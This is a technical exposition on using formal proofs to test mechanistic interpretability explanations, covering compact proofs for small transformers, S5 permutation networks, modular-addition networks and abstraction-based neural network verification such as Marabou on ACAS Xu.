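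### Why more understanding went with looser bounds

Across all the proofs, more understanding goes with worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Within a class of proofs, more faithful understanding goes with tighter bounds. But the classes that use the most understanding also compress the network most, and compression loses information.

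"More understanding" has two meanings here. An explanation can be more detailed, so that the proof has less to enumerate, or more faithful, so that the proof has less error to bound. The claim that the QK table has rank one is detailed and lets the verifier skip a multiplication, but it is slightly false, so the verifier has to bound the difference between the actual table and the rank-one version.

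### Does faithfulness tighten the bound at a fixed length?

Gross and colleagues could vary faithfulness while keeping the proof the same because the QK table is closer to rank one in some of the 151 networks than in others. They measured this closeness by dividing the table's largest singular value, which gives the size of its main rank-one part, by the second largest. The ratio averages about 620, with a standard deviation of 130. They then plotted the ratio against the proved bound, as a fraction of true accuracy, for the sub-cubic proofs that use the rank-one approximation.

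The bounds were tighter in networks with a higher ratio. The trend was clearest for the strategy that limits the attention error using singular values, where the best straight line was

bound / true accuracy = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44

with an R² of 0.41. This means that the line accounts for 41% of the variation in the bound between networks. The effect is modest: going from one standard deviation below the average ratio to one above it raises the predicted bound from about 54% of the true accuracy to 59%. The trend was also positive in the four other settings, with R² values of 0.37, 0.23, 0.42 and 0.22.

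This is more direct evidence than the correlation with proof length, because the same verifier runs on every network. But part of the result follows from how the verifier works, so some trend was to be expected. The strategy with the clearest trend bounds the error by √2 times the largest singular value of the remainder. If the verifier removes exactly the main rank-one part, that value is the second singular value of the original table. The table's largest singular value varies by only about 5% between networks and its second by more than 20%, so a low ratio of first to second mostly means a large second value. A larger second value raises the limit on the error, which loosens the verifier's bound.

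The comparison also covers only one claim in the explanation. It has no similar measure of how faithfully "the head copies the tokens it attends to" describes each network. No one changed the ratio in a network to see whether the bound changed. Networks with a cleaner QK table might also have a cleaner OV table, and a straight-line fit can't separate the two effects.

Later accounts are less cautious. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that the experiments show faithful explanations leading to tighter bounds and more efficient proofs. The claim about tighter bounds matches the results at a fixed proof length, with the qualifications above. The claim about more efficient proofs conflates the two meanings of understanding, because a more detailed explanation shortened the proofs, and the bounds got worse as a result.

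### Does a failure to compress show a lack of understanding?

Gross and colleagues suggest reading poor bounds as a sign of gaps in understanding, and say their difficulties in writing proofs are really difficulties in understanding networks. Their main example is the OV table. They could not shorten it, and they think this is partly because they don't know how it copies.

They also give a different reason in the same paper. The max row-diff trick, which shortened the treatment of the other tables, has no obvious application to the OV table, and they expect to need a more elaborate algorithm for checking convex hulls (the smallest convex shapes that contain given sets of points). That would be a gap in proof technique, since a person could know exactly how the copying works and still lack a quick way to verify it.

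Their own results show how much a bound can depend on proof technique. For the low-rank direct path, a version of the proof that relied on singular value decomposition alone guaranteed an accuracy of 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. Better methods for bounding sums and errors raised the guarantee to 63.3%. Both versions used the same explanation of the direct path, that it is close to low-rank and has little effect. If the team had stopped at the first version, they might have concluded that they didn't understand the direct path.

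The mean+diff trick makes a similar difference, raising the basic sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2% without changing the rounded number of operations or unexplained dimensions. Applying the trick still takes understanding, because someone has to notice where it will help, but the measure of understanding doesn't include this.

Gross and colleagues sketch extra tables that could recover some of the lost accuracy within the same limit on computation. The tables could let the sub-cubic verifier certify some of the sequences it currently cannot, but Gross and colleagues have not written the code.

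The QK table, on the other hand, shows signs of structure that the explanation misses. After removing the main parts of the four matrices, the team replaced the remaining entries with random ones of similar size and multiplied the matrices again. The largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. In the real network it was 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. The team suspects that training allows bigger errors for large tokens because a large maximum is usually further from the next largest number.

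A shorter check may also not exist, however well someone understands the network. Gross gave Filan the example of random vectors in a high-dimensional space, which are almost always nearly at right angles to one another. This explains why the vectors rarely interfere. But to prove it for a particular set of vectors, a verifier has to compare them in pairs. Gross said that a faster method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless the vectors were chosen systematically. The OV table may have the same problem. If the network copies 64 tokens by giving them vectors that overlap only slightly, checking every pair of tokens takes about as much work as multiplying out the table.

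## Can proofs decide between rival explanations of the same network?

Gross and colleagues tested their own explanation, and nobody had proposed a different one. Two later studies applied the proof test to networks that other researchers had already explained. One examined networks that combine permutations, for which two teams had described different algorithms, and the other examined networks for modular addition, whose published explanation treated one layer as a black box.

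### Networks that combine permutations

A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and five objects have 120 permutations. The product x⋆y is the permutation that results from applying y first and then x. With this product, the 120 permutations form a group called S₅. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining two elements, an element that changes nothing when combined with another, and an inverse for every element.

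Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to compute x⋆y, using a random sample of the 14,400 possible pairs. Each network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and computes a logit for each of the 120 possible answers z:

logit(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

Neuron i adds one number that depends on x to another that depends on y. ReLU then replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The neuron multiplies the result by an output weight uᵢ(z) and adds it to the logit of each answer z. An explanation has to describe a pattern in these numbers that makes the logit of x⋆y the highest.

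### Two accounts of one algorithm

The older account uses representations, which assign a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their product. For example, rotations represent addition modulo n, because turning by one angle and then another is the same as turning by their sum. A representation is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones, and each finite group has a limited number of irreducible representations. The two that matter most for S₅ are the sign representation, which is 1 if a permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number, and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices.

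Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network looks up the matrices of x and y, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix of each possible answer z. The logit for z is the sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest when z is the right answer. In their main network, the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. Removing the standard representation of the product from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

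Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same design on the same task but reached a different conclusion. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. They found neurons whose values are nearly constant on cosets. A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place. Combining each of its members with one fixed element gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that send object 1 to place 5.

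A typical neuron tests whether the product sends 1 to 5. Suppose y sends 1 to j′ and x sends j to 5. The product then sends 1 to 5 exactly when j = j′. The neuron gives x the number v(j) and y the number −v(j′), where v(1) to v(5) might be 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If the product sends 1 to 5, the two numbers cancel and the neuron stays at zero. If the neuron is active, the product doesn't send 1 to 5, so the output weights lower the logits of the 24 answers that do. Other neurons test other statements of the form "the product sends p to q", and 25 such statements are enough to identify any permutation.

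Stander and colleagues also backed their account with ablations. In 126 of 128 networks, accuracy did not change when they removed every neuron that failed their test for concentration on cosets.

### What both accounts left open

Wu and colleagues found that both teams were right about individual neurons. Each neuron draws on a single irreducible representation and is nearly constant on cosets. They also proved that a neuron's weights have both properties exactly when they come from what they call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ only rearrange. For the standard representation, the smallest such set has five vectors, evenly spaced in four-dimensional space. A permutation's matrix moves these vectors the same way the permutation moves the five objects. The number v(j) is the j-th vector's coordinate along some direction a.

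Their main addition is that the network has a neuron, or a group of neurons with the same total weight, for each of the 25 statements, and that all of these neurons use the same direction a and therefore the same five numbers v. A short calculation shows why this works.

An active neuron lowers the logits of the 24 answers that fit its statement, relative to the other 96. Exactly five of the 25 statements are true of any answer z, one for each object. Apart from an amount that is the same for all answers, the logit of z is therefore minus the total activity of five neurons. If z is the right answer, all five are at zero. If z is wrong, let w = x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹, which is the permutation that separates z from the right answer. The total is

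ReLU(v(w(1)) − v(1)) + … + ReLU(v(w(5)) − v(5))

Because w only rearranges the same five numbers, if some of the differences are negative, others must be positive. If the five numbers are all different, every wrong answer has a loss. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the smallest possible loss is 2, when w swaps two neighbouring values, so the right answer leads by at least 2.

This total depends on w but not on x and y separately. Changing the inputs changes which answer receives which logit, but the margin between the best and second-best answers is always the same. Wu and colleagues call this symmetry bi-equivariance, and it lets a single run of the idealised network cover all 14,400 pairs.

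The coset account doesn't imply this result. It allows each neuron to have its own five values, which can be so close together that the neuron barely activates when it should. It requires the output weights to be lower on the coset but doesn't otherwise constrain them, and it omits the bias, which is large in practice. The representation account has a different gap, because it states that the ReLU step multiplies matrices but doesn't show how.

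### The verifier for group networks

The verifier receives the explanation as a list that labels each neuron with a representation, the vectors from the ρ-set, the direction a and a scale. It checks that the vectors form a ρ-set and that the directions and scales match across neurons. It then builds the idealised network and runs it once to find its margin.

The next step is to bound the error. Let h and h̃ be the hidden activations of the real and idealised networks on a given pair, and let U and Ũ be their output weights, with one row for each answer. The difference in any logit is at most

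(longest row of U − Ũ) · |h| + (longest row of Ũ) · |h − h̃| + largest difference in bias

where |h| is the length of the vector h. The first term covers errors in the output weights and the second covers errors in the hidden layer. The verifier visits every pair of inputs to compute h and h̃, but it avoids computing all 120 logits for each one. It adds the error in the correct answer's logit, which it can compute exactly, and certifies the pair if the margin exceeds the total.

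For m neurons and a group of n elements, the number of steps is proportional to mn³ for brute force and mn² for the verifier. For S₅ these rates differ by a factor of 120, but the measured speedup was only about threefold. Brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds and the verifier took 0.75.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a verifier for the coset account. It builds an idealised network by averaging each neuron's weights over the cosets, then uses the worst case for whatever the account doesn't specify. It certified nothing for any network, because the error bounds were larger than the idealised networks' positive margins. Training networks without a bias, to remove one of the gaps, didn't help.

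Wu and colleagues built no verifier for the representation account, so their report that they got no non-vacuous bounds from earlier explanations alone rests on one attempt to turn the coset account into a proof. They concede that the worst-case assumptions they used to fill the gaps in that account may have been stronger than necessary, and someone else might fill them with weaker ones.

### The networks that resisted proof

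The ρ-set verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The average bound was 50.4%, but few bounds were near the average. About half were close to 100%, and most of the others were 0%.

Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor bounds depart from the explanation in one of two ways. In some, the direction a varies from neuron to neuron. Each neuron can still test its own statement, but the margin may differ between inputs, so one run no longer covers all of them. In others, neurons are missing for some of the 25 statements. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms.

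| Networks trained on S₅ | Share of networks | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 50.4% |
| Neither departure found | 55% | 91.7% |
| At least one departure found | 45% | about 0% |

The last figure follows from the other two averages. It also follows that about ten networks showed neither departure but still had bounds below 95%. Their shortfall is still unexplained.

All 100 networks have the single-neuron properties that the two earlier teams described, so by the earlier standards even the networks that departed from the ρ-set account would have counted as explained. Wu and colleagues only realised that they didn't understand these networks because they tried and failed to prove bounds for them. The proof test therefore guided their investigation as well as grading a finished explanation.

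A proof could also fail because the program that finds the explanation missed a good one. The program has to sort the neurons' vectors into clusters, and this step is fragile. The team ran it several times for each network and kept the explanation that gave the best bound. That bound is still valid because the verifier is sound, but every run could have missed a better explanation. For the networks with a varying direction, separate evidence suggests a real difference. They tend to have higher losses and larger weights, as if training had found a worse solution.

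The explanation covers fewer networks for some other groups. One or both departures appeared in 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects, and in 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects. Missing neurons were much more common there than in S₅.

Other evidence for the ρ-set account doesn't depend on proofs. Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks learn the standard representation more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Across all the representations of S₅, networks more often learn those with smaller ρ-sets. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that training drives each neuron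 to a single irreducible representation, with a simple rank-one pattern of weights that matches across layers. Their theorem applies to any finite group, but it assumes that the network squares its activations instead of using ReLU and trains on every pair. For groups like S₅ it describes neurons one at a time, so it doesn't settle whether they share a direction.

### The same causal tests on a network without cosets

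Stander and colleagues wrote that they became confident in their account only after causal experiments, in which they altered the networks and found that accuracy changed as the account predicted in every case. For instance, the account predicted that swapping the numbers for x and y would ruin performance, because the left and right inputs use different cosets, and that reversing the signs of both would do no harm, because numbers that cancel would still cancel.

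Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero, so the coset account can't apply. The results were still similar.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the numbers for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
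| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss of the S₅ networks, a strange result that Stander and colleagues thought only their account predicted. Wu and colleagues give a more general explanation. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and in these networks the t/2 parts add up to zero across neurons, so the replacement roughly doubles the logits. This lowers the loss of any network that is already nearly always right.

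The experiments could have refuted the coset account, but their success supported it only weakly because a different algorithm would also have passed. But the comparison relies on a strict definition of a coset. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) defines approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together when one moves around the circle in steps of a suitable size. These also exist when the modulus is prime, and neurons in networks for modular addition are active on them. If both kinds of network share this looser structure, their similar responses are less surprising. The experiments would then support the looser account but would not show that the S₅ networks use exact cosets.

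### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition on a circle, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two algorithms that networks learn for addition modulo 59. Both first place each number a on a circle at the angle ka, where the frequency k is a whole multiple of 2π/59. A network usually uses several frequencies at once.

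The clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires the network to multiply the coordinates of the two points. The logit of an answer c is then proportional to

cos(k(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling that angle gives the sum, 6. The midpoint of 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1, and doubling gives 2, which is 14 modulo 12. The resulting logit has an extra factor:

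|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On the clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, so the algorithm can't distinguish their sums. Using several frequencies reduces the problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. For a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits and the clock formula for about 75%.

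This explanation didn't show how the hidden layer doubles an angle, although it looked complete. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by running the network on every pair of numbers, and under the proof test a step checked this way counts as unexplained.

### A hidden layer that estimates an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the doubling happens. They studied a transformer whose attention weights are fixed, so it averages its two inputs before a hidden layer of 512 neurons. Almost every neuron responds mainly to one frequency. Within a frequency, neurons differ in their phase φ, the angle by which each one shifts its input. A neuron with phase φ computes ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)], up to a factor shared by all neurons of that frequency. Its effect on the logit of c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). The output phase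 is almost exactly twice the input phase, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

With infinitely many neurons and evenly spread phases, the sum over neurons would be an integral, and this integral has a simple value:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. To see why, let θ = φ + k(a + b)/2. The shift makes no difference to an integral over a full circle. The left side becomes the integral of ReLU(cos θ) · cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)). Expanding the second cosine gives one term with cos 2θ and another with sin 2θ. The sine term cancels out because it has opposite signs at θ and −θ. What remains is cos(k(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is 2/3.

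The real network has finitely many neurons, so it estimates the integral with rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. The rectangle's width comes from the size of the neuron's weights, and its height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase. No single neuron therefore performs the doubling as a separate operation.

To test this explanation, Yip and colleagues bounded the error of the rectangles without running through the inputs. They used the fact that the curve's slope is never more than 2 in absolute value, whatever a, b and c are. At a distance d from a neuron's phase, the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most 2d. The total error is then at most

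2 · Σᵢ ∫ |φ − φᵢ| dφ

where each integral runs over the width of one rectangle. A further term covers neurons whose output phase isn't exactly double their input phase. The computation needs one step per neuron, and since it doesn't involve a, b or c, the result holds for every input.

Their main network uses four frequencies. The table below gives the errors as a fraction of the integral's average size, so a bound of 1 or more would be no better than estimating every integral as zero.

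| Frequency (multiple of 2π/59) | True error, from every input | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are 11 to 16 times the true errors. They assume that the rectangles' errors all add up, but many cancel in the network. Where rectangles overlap, the estimate is too high, and where they leave a gap nearby, it is too low by a similar amount. Yip and colleagues saw this cancellation but didn't know how to compute it efficiently. The explanation is accurate to within 5%, and most of the looseness in the bounds comes from missing mathematics about uneven rectangles.

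These figures are also weaker guarantees than the accuracy bounds for the S₅ networks, because they imply nothing about how many sums the network gets right. They cover only the part of the hidden layer that comes from the |t|/2 half of ReLU and leave out several smaller contributions to the logits.

### The check on 151 networks

To check whether the main network was typical, the team trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, the "good" networks, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons did not match. Among the 100 good networks, the doubled phase held closely for all frequencies in 78, and the phases passed a rough test of evenness in 54.

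The good networks give 358 combinations of network and frequency. In 295 of these (82%), the true errors were all below 0.1. For those 295, the median bound on the integral's error was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for the naive estimate of zero. These two numbers are on a different scale from the table above, but dividing the first by the second gives a relative bound of about 0.47, close to the best result for the main network.

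Yip and colleagues conclude that their method gives a non-vacuous bound whenever a network performs numerical integration. This nearly holds for the cases they counted, where 99% of the bounds beat the naive estimate. But they chose those cases by measuring the true errors, which requires running all the inputs. The median of 0.40 therefore measures how well the proof works once someone knows that the explanation fits. It is little evidence of how well the proof works for the 51 networks and 63 combinations they set aside.

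### A pizza network with clock logits

The team also compared the main network's complete logits with the two formulas and found a result that the study's bounds could not have revealed. The clock formula fit better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 for the pizza formula, even though the network can't perform the clock algorithm's multiplication in its attention layer. For the |t|/2 half of ReLU alone, the pizza formula fit better, with 0.99 against 0.85 for the clock formula.

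The difference comes from a weaker second frequency in most neurons, at twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c))

When two numbers are opposite each other on the main circle, the pizza algorithm fails, but cos(k(a − b)) is −1 and the term raises the logit of the right answer. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra circles but thought they played no significant role in the finished network, because the circles alone gave an accuracy of only 16.7%. The extra circles matter in combination with the main ones, which Yip and colleagues discovered by fitting formulas to the logits, an ordinary measurement on all the inputs.

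McCracken and colleagues go further and question whether the clock and the pizza are rivals at all. They argue that both carry out the same abstract algorithm, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset and the correct sum is where these sets overlap. On this view, the two differ like programs that run the same search with different data structures. A bound on the error of an integral can't settle which level of description is right, because the disagreement isn't about the size of that error.

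### Truer or more complete?

The S₅ results are an unusually clear case of an explanation that is true but incomplete. Wu and colleagues proved that any neuron that fits the ρ-set account is also constant on cosets, so if that account is true of a network, what Stander and colleagues observed about its neurons must be true as well. Yet for many networks, the ρ-set verifier proved an accuracy near 100% and the coset verifier proved 0%. The ρ-set bound is higher because the ρ-set account includes facts that the accuracy proof needs, above all that the neurons share a direction and cover all 25 statements.

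A tight bound is still evidence that an explanation is true, because a false explanation of the hidden layer would normally produce a large error and a poor bound. But differences within the margin don't worsen the bound, and another explanation might support an equally good one. A tight bound also doesn't settle whether "multiplies matrices" is a fair description of what the ρ-set circuit does.

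As with the four-input function, an explanation that suffices for one property may not suffice for another. Wu and colleagues tried to reuse their method to bound the networks' loss, which measures their confidence in the right answers, but got no meaningful bounds. For the networks that fit the explanation, the idealised versions always had a lower loss than the real ones, so the deviations that the explanation leaves out affect confidence.

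Wu and colleagues therefore regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound as only weak evidence against it. The pizza network supports this caution, because the error bounds proved for it were more than ten times too large even though the explanation was nearly exact.

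## How can a simplified network prove a property of the full one?

Wu and colleagues built their idealised network from an explanation that people had worked out. In formal verification, the field that proves whether hardware and software meet their specifications, researchers have written programs that simplify a network and prove the property on the result. They wanted to make proofs about larger networks feasible and were not trying to interpret them. The simplified networks can suffice for a proof even if nobody understands them.

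### Over-approximation

Take a network N with a single output, and suppose the property is that N(x) never exceeds a limit c for any input x in a stated region. A simplified network A over-approximates N if

N(x) ≤ A(x) for every x in the region

A verifier can then work on A alone. If A never exceeds c, neither does N. If A exceeds c on some input, N may still stay within the limit, so the next step is to run N on that input. If N exceeds c too, the input is a genuine counterexample and the property is false. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, an effect of the simplification, and the property could still be true or false.

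*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) puts more complicated properties into this form by adding a few neurons to the network. For instance, to prove that the logit for one answer never exceeds the logit for another, one can add an output equal to the first logit minus the second and prove that it is never above 0. Because exact verification can take exponentially longer as a network grows, even a modest reduction in size can save a lot of computation.

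### Merging neurons that push the output the same way

A network with two hidden neurons shows how Elboher and colleagues build an over-approximation:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 0.8x₂)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1. To merge the neurons, the program gives the new neuron the larger of the two weights on each input and the sum of the two output weights. The result is

A(x) = 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

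Since x₂ is never negative, x₁ + x₂ is at least x₁ + 0.8x₂, so A is never below y. A is at most 4, which proves that y is at most 4.5.

The merge would be unsound if x₂ could be negative. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, y is 0.2 but A is 0. This problem doesn't arise in deeper layers, because their inputs have already passed through a ReLU.

Merging neurons with opposite effects would also be unsound. If the second neuron had an output weight of −1, y would equal 0.2x₂. The merged neuron would have an output weight of 1 − 1 = 0, so A would always be 0. A verifier checking A would then certify that y never exceeds 0.1, even though y is 0.2 when x₂ = 1.

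The program therefore sorts the neurons before merging them. Working backwards from the output, it checks whether increasing each neuron's value would raise or lower the final output. If a neuron does both through different paths, as can happen in a deep network, the program replaces it with up to four copies that have the same incoming weights and divide the outgoing ones among them. Each copy's outgoing weights are all positive or all negative, and they connect only to neurons that raise the output or only to neurons that lower it. Together the copies have the same effect as the original neuron, so the network still computes the same function.

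The program can then safely merge any neurons of the same type within a layer. It takes the largest incoming weights for neurons that raise the output and the smallest for neurons that lower it, so each merge can only increase the final output. Merging as much as possible leaves at most four neurons in every hidden layer.

### Splitting them again when the proof fails

Suppose someone wants to prove that y is at most 3.9. This is true, because the largest value of y is 2 + 1.8 = 3.8. But the verifier finds that A reaches 4 when both inputs are 1. Running the original network on those inputs gives 3.8, so the counterexample is spurious. To prove the claim, the program has to split the merged neuron, which in this case restores the original network.

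In counterexample-guided refinement, the program starts with a coarse abstraction and checks the property. If it finds a spurious counterexample, it splits off a neuron and tries again. Each split keeps the abstraction's output at or above the original network's and can only bring the two closer. The loop ends, provided the verifier does, because in the worst case the program splits every merged neuron and checks the full network.

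With more neurons, the program can often stop earlier. Add a third neuron, ReLU(0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂), to the example, and suppose the claim is that the new output is at most 4.5. The true maximum is 4.1. Merging all three neurons gives 3 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which reaches 6 when both inputs are 1. For each neuron, Elboher and colleagues multiply how much the merge changed one of its incoming weights by how much it changed the neuron's value on the counterexample. They split off the neuron with the largest product.

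| Original neuron | Value at (1, 1) | Value after merging | Largest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₁ + 0.8x₂) | 1.8 | 2 | 0.04 |
| ReLU(0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂) | 0.3 | 2 | 1.53 |

Splitting off the third neuron lowers the abstraction's maximum to 4.3, which proves the claim with two neurons instead of three. A limit of 4.2 also holds, but to prove it the program would have to separate the first two neurons as well. For the same network, the amount of detail a proof needs depends on the property.

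### Tests on collision-avoidance networks

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 310 neurons, 300 of them hidden. They compared the existing verifier Marabou with a version of it that used abstraction, and allowed 20 hours for each query.

| | 90 queries on two properties | 900 robustness queries |
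|---|---|---|
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with abstraction | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time, with abstraction | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Average size of the final abstract network | 385 neurons | 104 neurons |

The median times cover only the queries that both versions solved. The robustness queries test whether a small change to the sensor readings could make the second-best advice overtake the best. The team chose inputs on which the best advice was well ahead, which left plenty of room for error, so a network about a third of the original size was usually enough. The same 45 networks needed far more detail for the other properties. But the averages leave out unsolved queries, and the version with abstraction failed on 88 more of the robustness queries than Marabou alone.

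For the first set of queries, the final abstract networks were larger on average than the originals. This is possible because sorting can increase the number of hidden neurons from 300 to 1,200 before any merging. The proofs were still much faster, so neuron count is a poor measure of how much an abstraction simplifies a proof.

### Replacing neurons with ranges

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, use another method to simplify a network for a given set of inputs. Their program computes a range containing every value each neuron can take on those inputs. It removes neurons whose ranges are narrow and close together, multiplies those ranges by the neurons' outgoing weights, and adds the results to the next layer. The simplified network then outputs a range that is certain to contain the original network's output. The method also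 works for networks that use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU.

In the two-neuron example, the first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1.8. Replacing both with their ranges shows that y lies between 0 and 3.8, which proves the limit of 3.9 that the merged neuron could not. But the ranges do not depend on the inputs, so they cannot prove another claim that the merged neuron can.

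| True claim | Merged neuron, 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | Fixed ranges |
|---|---|---|
| y is at most 4.5 | proved | proved |
| y is at most 3.9 | not proved | proved |
| y is at most 2 whenever x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 | proved | not proved |

Neither abstraction is better for every purpose. The property determines what kind of detail the proof needs as well as how much.

Ladner and Althoff tested their method on networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They let every pixel vary by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, 5% to 15% of the neurons remained, depending on the network, and the reduced networks were still enough to verify every image. Many neurons barely change in such a small region, so a fixed range describes them well.

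Allowing wider ranges removes more neurons but makes the output less certain. In one network with six layers of 200 neurons, loosening the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.1 reduced the share of neurons remaining from 42% to 24% and the share of images that could be verified from 100% to 69%. The full program therefore starts with a very small network and enlarges it until the proof succeeds.

A small abstraction can give output ranges too wide to prove anything. Ladner and Althoff describe a rival method that reduced the ACAS Xu networks to 10 neurons, but its output ranges extended up to 10¹⁷ in each direction. Their own method kept 61% of the neurons on an ACAS Xu example and reduced the verification time from 7.4 to 4.2 seconds.

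Merging neurons that behave similarly on sampled inputs does not by itself bound the error on other inputs. *DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons whose values are close on every input in a dataset, keeping one neuron to represent the others. Ladner and Althoff report that this method shrinks networks substantially without a formal guarantee, but that 80% to 90% of the neurons remain when the error must be guaranteed.

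### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier that is sound in theory may still have bugs in its code. Some verifiers therefore output a proof that an independent program can check, but these proofs can be very large. Marabou's proof is a tree of cases whose size can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

In 2025, Elboher and colleagues proposed their two-module proofs partly to shorten these records. Marabou would produce its record only for the abstract network, built by Ladner and Althoff's method. This record should be shorter because the abstract network has fewer neurons. The second module would prove that a property verified for the abstract network also holds for the original.

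A checker can confirm the second module layer by layer. It compares the remaining weights with the original ones and recomputes the ranges that replaced the missing neurons. In the paper's small example, three neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −5. The checker confirms that they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output. This check doesn't depend on why the program chose those three neurons.

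The proposed algorithm first uses any fast verifier to search for a suitable abstraction, and produces a record only after establishing that the property holds. Elboher and colleagues had not yet implemented the algorithm, so the expected savings are unmeasured. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports results for a different approach, which trims the record instead of the network. This made Marabou's proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by up to 88%, but verification took 5% to 24% longer.

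### Finding input features that provably suffice

Abstract networks can also help explain individual predictions. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) look for a set of input features, such as pixels, that is sufficient for a prediction. A set is sufficient if fixing its features' values guarantees that the network gives the same answer however the other features vary within a stated radius. The set of all features is always sufficient, so they look for a minimal set, which stops being sufficient if any single feature is removed.

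Suppose the two-neuron network classifies an input as "low" when y is at most 1.9, and we want to explain its classification of x₁ = x₂ = 0. If x₁ stays at 0, y can rise only to 1.8 as x₂ varies from 0 to 1, so x₁ alone is sufficient to guarantee "low". If x₂ stays at 0 instead, y can reach 2 as x₁ varies, so x₂ alone is not sufficient.

The merged neuron reaches 2 in both cases. A program working with this neuron would have to keep both features, and could drop x₂ only after splitting it. Bassan and colleagues prove that any set of features sufficient for the abstract network is also sufficient for the original, but the reverse is not always true. A coarse abstraction therefore gives a valid explanation that may be larger than necessary.

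The program starts with all the features and tries to free them one at a time. It first uses a network with 10% of the original neurons. When that network is too coarse to settle whether a feature can be freed, the program adds another 10% and tries again. If it runs to the end, it finds the same minimal set as a program that uses the full network throughout. Starting with a smaller network saves time and gives a smaller explanation if the program has to stop early.

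| Images | Time, full network | Time, with abstraction | Pixels kept at the time limit, full network | Pixels kept at the time limit, with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (784 pixels) | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (1,024 pixels) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
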